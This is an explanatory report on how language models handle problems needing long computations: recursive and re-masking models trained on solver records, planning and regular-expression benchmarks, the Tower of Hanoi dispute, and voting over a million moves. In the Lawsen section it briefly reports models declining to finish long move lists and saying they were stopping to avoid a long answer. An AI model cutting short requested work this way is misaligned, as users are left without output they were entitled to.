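PENCIL's steps matched the solver's only 78% of the time on the largest puzzles and 83% on 10-variable SAT. In both tasks, its longest contexts exceeded the 2,048-token limit (3,335 tokens for the puzzle and 2,507 for SAT). So a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the network carried out the whole search. On QBF, where every context fit within the limit, its steps always matched the solver's.

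### Baselines with different training

In Sudoku, a solver often has to guess a digit and, if the guess is wrong, undo everything that followed from it. Yang and colleagues gave their diffusion model three tokens for each cell: its digit, a color for the guess it depends on, and a marker for guesses and contradictions. When a guess fails, the model re-masks the cells with that color and tries another digit.

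After training on 100 puzzles, it solved 99.28% of the test puzzles. The scores for comparison come from earlier work by Kim and colleagues, whose networks all trained on 1.8 million puzzles:

| Model | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| left to right, no guidance on the order of cells | 42 million | 9.73% |
| left to right, with guidance on the order | 42 million | 87.18% |
| diffusion without erasing, basic rule for choosing cells | 6 million | 6.88% |
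| diffusion without erasing, best rule for choosing cells | 6 million | 89.49% |
| re-masking diffusion, 100 training puzzles | 1.2 million | 99.28% |

(Six layers of the width given in the paper's appendix would have about 4.7 million parameters, not 1.2 million. That is still fewer than in any of the other networks.)

The 100 puzzles were hard, and each gave about 25,000 training steps, so the network learned from about 2.5 million steps in total. The contrast between 100 and 1.8 million puzzles is therefore misleading. The training steps also showed the network how to backtrack. The higher score could come from the ability to erase, the detailed training steps, or both, and the comparison doesn't show which.

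A graph-editing test is better controlled. The task is to remove as few edges as possible so that no path leads from one given node to another. Yang and colleagues trained a re-masking model and a left-to-right model with the same configuration on 100,000 graphs. The left-to-right model had to describe each edit by its type, its position and the new symbol. Its accuracy fell from 90% with four nodes to 43% with five and 0.3% with six, while the re-masking model stayed above 99.9% up to 10 nodes. This shows that editing directly can be much easier to learn than describing edits. The result is only weak evidence about hard search, because a polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem.

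Yang and colleagues trained the recursive model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on SAT problems written as stories. In one, five scientists decide whether to join a project, with conditions such as "Either Alice joins the project or Carol does not join." The model simplifies the conditions and calls itself with "Alice=True". If that call returns "No", it tries "Alice=False". Each call also contains the original problem.

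The training puzzles had at most 30 clauses and 15 variables. The hard test puzzles had 31 to 50 clauses. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| recursive model, fine-tuned | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-14B | 84.3% | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 55.2% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 52.9% |

Each of the recursive model's scores is based on 100 puzzles. For 64 correct answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 73%, so the model is probably better than guessing on the hard set, but perhaps only slightly.

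The other models, from 2024 and 2025, had no training on these solver records. A fairer test would fine-tune the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same records, each written out as one long chain. Without that test, the high scores on easy and medium puzzles could come mostly from the fine-tuning rather than recursion.

### A matched comparison on Go

The Go experiment does have such controls. Yang and colleagues solved the 4×4 game exactly by working backwards from its final positions, and turned the results into proofs. If the player to move can win, the proof gives a winning move and shows that the opponent then loses. If that player must lose, the proof covers every legal move. They left out positions whose proofs would involve a draw.

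They then trained the same small network on these proofs in three formats, with the same number of updates for each. They also trained on the 80,000 positions with the shortest proofs and tested on positions with longer ones.

| | Full chain | PENCIL | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole proof correct, similar positions | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| whole proof correct, longer proofs | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
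| final answer correct, similar positions | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| final answer correct with a valid proof, similar positions | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| longest active context, in tokens, similar positions | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

To score a whole proof, the researchers gave the network the correct text up to each point and checked its next token. A proof counted only if every token was right. A network that passes this test would also write the same proof by itself, as long as it always picks the likeliest token. Testing on correct text often overstates how well a network performs, because in real use one mistake can lead to others, but this matters less when every token must be right.

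The measure doesn't show what happens after a mistake. In free runs on 256 similar positions, all three formats nearly always ended with the right answer, even when the proof differed from the solver's. Some of these differing proofs were valid, but others contained illegal or inconsistent steps. The researchers don't report final answers for the longer proofs, so the gap in correct answers could be much smaller than the gap between 38.5% and 1.0%.

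The recursive model probably handles longer proofs better because it only has to repeat a familiar kind of task more times, in contexts of nearly the same length. A full chain averaged 677 tokens in training and 6,956 in the test. The recursive model's average number of contexts rose from about 35 to 316, but their average length rose only from 29 to 31 tokens.

It still made mistakes. If errors were equally likely at every token, getting 38.5% of the longer proofs right would mean roughly one wrong token in 10,000, compared with about one in 1,500 for the full chain, which got 1.0% right.

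These proofs also omit much of the search. By the researchers' definition, a proof for a winning position goes straight to a winning move, so the network has to pick that move without examining the alternatives. On such a small board, it may be able to do this by recognizing similar positions.

### Why small instances can't confirm a complexity class

A complexity class describes how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets arbitrarily large. With 10 variables, an exhaustive search has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assignments to check and an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs 1,000, so no measurement at that size can distinguish the two. With 50 variables, the search has about a quadrillion assignments to check, while the n³ algorithm needs 125,000 steps.

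Small problems can also be solved by other methods, such as looking up stored answers. A 4×4 Go board has at most 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, arrangements of stones, so a computer can store an answer for each. The solver that produced the training data did essentially that. The 4×4 version is not a test of exponential-time reasoning just because the general version of Go is EXPTIME-complete.

We also can't extrapolate from perfect scores. A model that gets 100 out of 100 answers right could still have a true accuracy of about 96%. If each extra variable doubles the length of a QBF search, the longest record grows from about 150,000 tokens with 10 variables to about 155 million with 20. An error rate of one in 10 million tokens would spoil fewer than 2% of the shorter runs but nearly all of the longer ones. PENCIL took about 40 seconds for 10 variables, so at that rate of growth it would take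 about 11 hours for 20.

Finally, the theorems require a correct answer on every input, but average accuracy over random formulas can miss rare inputs on which the network always fails.

### Rules that fit the training data

Many rules can fit the same training examples, so a network may learn the wrong one even if it could represent the correct one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, by Yang and colleagues, studies this with an idealized learner that always picks the shortest rule, measured in bits, that fits its examples.

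Suppose the correct rule has k bits and the learner has n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule it picks is wrong on at most a fraction

(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

of new examples from the same source. The reason is that there are few short rules, and a bad one is unlikely to fit all n examples by luck. For a rule of 10,000 bits, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.7%.

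An ordinary chain-of-thought transformer can apply the recursive model's rule to the full trace with a constant factor more parameters. If this made the rule three times as long, the bound would rise to about 2.1%. So hiding the rest of the trace should make little difference on problems like those in training.

The bound gives no guarantee for other kinds of problems. Suppose the task is to recognize strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and the training strings have at most four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings fits all the examples and may be shorter than a rule that compares the counts, but it fails on 000111.

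A full trace contains many irrelevant patterns that could support such shortcuts. Suppose the learner finds a rule for full traces that is shorter than any rule that fits the data by reading only the active context. That rule must get some subproblem from the training data wrong when the subproblem appears alone. Otherwise, it would also fit the data by reading only the active context, which contradicts the assumption.

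The recursive model can't make this mistake because it reads only the active context, but that doesn't help it with new kinds of subproblems. Actual training also doesn't search for the shortest rule, so the theory identifies possible failures but doesn't predict how often they occur.

### Planted shortcuts and longer traces

Yang and colleagues built such shortcuts into arithmetic problems to see whether trained networks would take them. All arithmetic was modulo 10, so only the last digit counted. In one test, the network had to evaluate z⁴ + y, where z was the result of a long calculation. In training, y was always z − z⁴, which made the answer equal to z. If z was 3, for example, z⁴ ended in 1, y was 2, and the answer was 3. A network that reads the full trace can copy z from the earlier calculation. The recursive model cannot, because its main context contains only z⁴ and y. It also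 cannot work out z from z⁴ alone, because different values of z can give the same z⁴.

The researchers then chose y independently. The full-trace network's accuracy fell from 100% to 7%, and it answered with z in 92.7% of cases. The recursive model still got 87.3% right. Across six such tests, the recursive model scored between 86% and 99.7%, and the full-trace network scored between 0.3% and 14.7%.

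These results are good evidence that a network will use a shortcut if the trace contains one. They don't show how common shortcuts are in ordinary training data. The researchers also designed the tests so that only the full-trace network could find the shortcut. They excluded a variant in which the recursive model could also find it and could learn the same wrong rule.

Without planted shortcuts, the two methods performed about equally on new problems of familiar length once they had enough training data. The recursive model needed fewer examples to get there. To test longer problems, Yang and colleagues trained both networks only on traces of up to 595 tokens:

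| Trace length, relative to the training limit | Full chain | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| more than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

Untrained position vectors probably caused at least part of the full chain's collapse, which is a simpler explanation than shortcuts. Both networks learned a separate vector for each position in the text. The full-chain network had vectors for 4,096 positions, but its training traces were too short to reach most of them, so it used untrained vectors on long traces. The recursive model's short contexts stayed mostly within positions seen in training. A different position encoding might improve the full chain's results. However, the Go networks used rotary encoding, which doesn't learn a vector for each position, and the full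 chain still did badly on longer proofs.

The recursive model's own decline is also related to length. On the longest traces, some of its individual contexts were longer than any in training. Excluding the problems with such contexts raised its accuracy from 76.4% to 85.0%.

The choice of procedure can matter as much as what the network reads. Yang and colleagues trained a diffusion model with about 200 parameters to decide whether a string has an even or odd number of ones, using the four possible two-bit strings as training data. It learned to delete any zeros in the first two bits, or both bits if they are ones. The string 1101 becomes 01 and then 1, so the number of ones is odd. By repeating this step, the model got every test string right at every length they tried. A much larger left-to-right model, which couldn't delete anything, failed on strings longer than those in its training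 data, even with up to 10,000 training examples. But the researchers had chosen the deletion procedure, and the small model only had to learn its four cases.

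## Tests of released models on problems that need long computations

The networks in the last section learned a search procedure from a solver's records. A released model has to recall or invent a procedure from the question alone and carry it out without error. In 2026, the best released models wrote valid plans hundreds of steps long, while weaker ones still made counting errors in a straight corridor.

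### Planning

In a planning task, the solver gets a starting situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether such a sequence exists is PSPACE-complete if the task lists every fact and action separately.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models without tools on 360 new tasks, 45 from each of eight domains. The model had to write out the whole plan, and a program checked it. Conventional planning programs, run for comparison, had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The table gives the number of tasks solved, including results for Gemini 3.1 Pro from a 2026 revision of the paper. The last column gives results for tasks in which random strings replaced all the meaningful names.

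| Domain | Best planning program | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| all 360 tasks | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

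(The first column shows Scorpion Maidu, the program with the highest total. Another program did better in Childsnack and Spanner.)

Progress has been fast. GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. One of GPT-5's valid plans has 1,729 steps.

The random names test whether a model merely remembers similar tasks. Gemini often identified four of the domains in its reasoning anyway, including Sokoban, so memory may have helped on those. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, and in those four domains it failed only 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved before the renaming.

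Results differed widely between domains. Gemini's overall lead comes mostly from Childsnack and Spanner, where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Blocksworld, where any valid plan counts, Gemini often used the easy method of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. The planning program was still well ahead in Sokoban, a PSPACE-complete puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. But it was even further ahead in Rovers, where finding any valid plan is much easier in theory, so the complexity class doesn't predict which tasks are hard for a model.

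Even the Sokoban tasks don't really test models on PSPACE-complete problems. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete only because some puzzles need exponentially many moves. If the plan has to be short enough to write out, a simple program can check it quickly, so the problem is in NP.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Sokoban maps that require no search. Each map is a corridor one cell wide and 5 to 100 cells long, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The solution is to move in one direction the right number of times. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B all became much less accurate beyond about 25 moves, mostly because they miscounted. On long corridors they often repeated the same step until they ran out of tokens.

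A planning program helped GPT-5-mini only a little. The model's description of the puzzle contained syntax errors in just 7 of 320 runs, but the model often got the corridor's length wrong, so the program correctly solved a different puzzle. Corrêa and colleagues' tasks name every cell, so a model doesn't have to count symbols in a drawing. This probably explains part of the gap between 25 moves and several hundred, though the best models in their tests were also stronger.

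The same division of labor worked well on the smaller planning tasks in *PlanBench*. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) used agents that translate each task into a formal planning language. With these agents, GPT-5.4 solved every task in three of the four sets and more than 90% in the fourth, far more than it solved alone. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the tasks with or without the agents.

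### Regular expressions

Deciding whether two regular expressions describe the same set of strings is EXPSPACE-complete if the expressions can use squaring and PSPACE-complete if they can't. *RegexPSPACE* (Jin, Hahn and Han, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,685 problems without squaring. In one task, the model decides whether two expressions are equivalent, as (a\*b\*)\* and (a|b)\* are. In the other, it has to find the shortest expression equivalent to a given one, which is also PSPACE-complete.

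The best model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B with its reasoning effort set to low. With five worked examples in the prompt, it judged 88% of the pairs correctly and found a shortest expression 69% of the time. The next best scores on the two tasks were 69% and 41%. A model that guessed would judge half of the pairs correctly.

With its reasoning effort set to high, the same model found a shortest expression only 9% of the time. It gave no valid answer for 35% of the pairs, but about 97% of the answers it did give were right. Jin and colleagues observed that reasoning models often repeated themselves or ran out of tokens, so the low score mainly reflects unfinished answers. (The pairs it finished may also have been the easier ones.)

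None of these models has more than 20 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of 2026 would do. The expressions are also short enough for an ordinary program to find every correct answer by exhaustive enumeration, which is how Jin and colleagues made the answer key.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

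In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapses on the Tower of Hanoi as disks are added. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini for complete lists of moves. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but its accuracy collapsed at around eight. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on how far such models can reason.

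In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied within days that the test had mistaken a limit on output length for a failure to reason. At about 10 tokens per move, the list for 12 disks takes 41,000 tokens, and the list for 13 takes 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid a very long answer. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

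Lawsen also found a clear mistake in River Crossing, another of the Apple puzzles. Pairs of people have to cross a river by boat under certain restrictions, and the puzzle has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three. The Apple researchers had counted those cases as failures by the models.

The revised version of "The Illusion of Thinking" leaves out the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The token limit can't explain the collapse in accuracy at eight disks, where the full list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens and the first wrong move came at around move 40. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help, and neither did making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token.

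Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the typing explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, often getting stuck moving disks back and forth, though the moves were legal. But on solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

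So the models of 2025 failed at exact execution, not only at printing long answers. They could write the method as a program but could not reliably follow it for a few hundred moves. The failure has little to do with hard computation, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, even though the full solution is exponentially long in the number of disks. The number of zeros at the end of k in binary determines which disk moves at step k. For example, 40 is 101000 in binary, which ends in three zeros, so the fourth-smallest disk moves at step 40.

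A constant risk of error per move doesn't fit the results either. If the first mistake comes at around move 40, the error rate is roughly 2.5% per move. A model with that rate would finish the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time, but Claude almost always finished them, so its error rate must have been higher on the larger puzzles.

### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and started a fresh context for every move. Each prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model answered with the next move and the resulting position, and a program copied these into the next prompt.

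In the terms of the earlier proofs, the model summarizes after every machine step. The position and the last move are a complete configuration, so the model needs nothing else from the past. As Meyerson and colleagues added disks, the error rate per move stayed about the same, unlike in the Apple experiment. Short contexts are a likely reason, although the two experiments also used different models.

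Even with short contexts, about one answer in a thousand was wrong, so the system asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these were wrong more often and tended to repeat the same mistakes.

Every prompt in the run included the strategy, and someone had already divided the task into single steps, which hasn't been done for most hard problems. So the run doesn't show that the model can plan a million moves ahead.

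### How errors add up, and what voting does

If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a run of T steps succeeds with probability

(1 − e)ᵀ.

If the error rate per step is e, the chance of success falls to one half after about 0.7/e steps, which is about 70 steps for an error rate of 1% and about 700 for 0.1%. For a million steps at 0.1%, the chance of success has 434 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

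Now suppose that the system repeats each step until one answer leads by k votes. In the worst case all the wrong answers agree with one another, and the right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + (e/(1 − e))ᵏ).

With e = 0.001 and k = 3, the remaining error is about one in a billion per step. The next table gives the probability that all 1,048,575 moves are right:

| Error rate of a single answer | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
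|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 34% | 98.9% |

Reaching a lead of three takes just over three answers per move on average, so the run needs about 3.2 million calls. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At an error rate of 0.1%, a lead of five would be enough for a trillion steps, though the run would need about five trillion calls.

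Voting has to happen at every step, because two complete lists of a million moves would almost never agree. The right answer also has to be more common than any wrong one. If the model makes the same mistake at some step 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of being right from 40% to 23%. Mistakes do cluster at particular steps in practice. For example, one step of the Hanoi run took 18 rounds of voting.

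### Executing the rules of a universal machine

Dale Schuurmans and colleagues avoided errors in another way when they ran a universal Lag system on gemini-1.5-pro-001 in 2024. The system has only 2,027 short rules, and the model applied every one correctly. The model always chose the likeliest token, so after one correct answer for a rule, all later uses of that rule will also be correct, as long as the hosted model is deterministic. Checking every case this way is impractical for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which has 3²⁰ positions, about 3.5 billion.

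But a model that takes many tokens to apply one rule is an extremely slow processor. Later systems have mostly used the model to write programs, which an ordinary computer then runs.

### Recursive Language Models

*Recursive Language Models* describes one such system. It stores the prompt in a variable in a Python environment and at first gives the model only a few facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model writes code that can store intermediate results in other variables and call a model on each piece of the text in a loop, so one short program can start thousands of calls. Only the beginning of any printed output goes back into the model's context. The final answer is also a variable, so it can be longer than the context.

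The first version, from December 2025, used one level of calls. A 2026 revision tests up to three, which means at most four open contexts in this report's terms. The main model was GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls:

| System | Research questions, 6–11 million tokens | Counting over a whole text, 131,000 tokens | Comparing all pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
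| code environment, no calls | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
| one level of calls | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
| two levels | 92 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| three levels | 92 | 58 | 76 |

On the research questions, nearly all of the gain comes from storing the text outside the context. GPT-5 on its own scores zero because its context window holds only 272,000 tokens. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored slightly higher, at 94%, when it had the text in a file. Calls matter more in the other two tasks, where the model must judge the meaning of nearly every line. The scores for comparing pairs rise steadily with depth, but they come from only 20 questions.

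Deeper recursion did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder's score on the counting task fell from 48 with one level of calls to 26 with two and 32 with three. It often wrote code with syntax errors, and it had more chances to make them with each added level.

The revision also includes LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many interdependent steps. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% with the code environment and one level of calls. The score rose from 36.6% to 93% in chess but fell from 26% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11% in computer science. Hints about how to divide the problems raised the average to 65.6% and put every subject above GPT-5.2 alone. Some of these gains may come from running Python code rather than from the calls, since a short program can search chess positions or check a logic puzzle without any further calls.

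Training also helps. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 recorded runs from unrelated tasks improved its performance in this system by a median of 28% across the four long-text benchmarks. Training another small model on texts of 64,000 tokens improved its performance on texts of a million tokens.

These results do not test the theorem about exponential time, which needs a stack exponentially many contexts deep. Three levels is a fixed depth. Comparing all pairs of lines takes only about n² steps, so the long-text results show better use of a limited context on problems that complexity theory counts as easy. The Python environment is also a general-purpose computer even without recursion.

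### Running time

Suppose a problem has 100 yes-or-no variables and no method of solving it is better than trying every assignment. There are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that tries a million per second would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. A billion such computers working in parallel would still need 40 million years.

A language model is a poor choice for this kind of search. If it used one token per assignment and generated 1,000 tokens per second, it would be a thousand times slower than that single computer. At a dollar per million tokens, checking every assignment of even 50 variables would cost about a billion dollars, whereas the computer would finish in 36 years without parallel processing. Each additional variable doubles the time and the cost.

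The same is true of problems with long answers. In the legend of the Tower of Hanoi, monks move 64 disks, which would take 585 billion years at one move per second.

### Worst cases and typical cases

These figures apply only to instances without a shortcut, and most instances that people care about have one. A problem is PSPACE-complete or NP-complete because of its hardest instances. If P ≠ PSPACE, every fast algorithm for QBF fails on some formulas, but those may be rare or very different from the ones that come up in practice. SAT solvers routinely solve formulas from chip design with more than a million variables. They can avoid trying every assignment because one contradiction can rule out an enormous number of them at once.

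The difficulty of random formulas depends heavily on how they are generated. With three variables per clause and few clauses, nearly every formula has many solutions, and it is easy to find one. With very many clauses, a search reaches contradictions early. The hardest formulas have an intermediate number of clauses, about 4.27 per variable, and roughly half of them have a solution.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) tests models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on formulas ranging from those that nearly all have solutions to those that nearly all have none. When nearly all the formulas have solutions, a model that always answers "satisfiable" is almost always right without reasoning, so a high score there is not enough to show that a model can solve the problem. Some models did give that answer every time in parts of the test, which left several measures undefined.

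How difficult a problem is also depends on the method used to solve it. For example, a formula might state that 101 pigeons sit in 100 holes, with no two in the same hole. Counting shows that this is impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the kind of reasoning behind most SAT programs, needs exponentially many steps to refute such formulas as the number of pigeons grows. A language model that recognizes the pattern could answer without a long computation.

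Other methods of generating SAT formulas seem to produce hard ones almost every time. For example, a formula can encode the task of finding a large number's two prime factors, so solving the formula is at least as hard as factoring the number. If the primes are random and large enough, no known program for ordinary computers can factor their product in a reasonable time.
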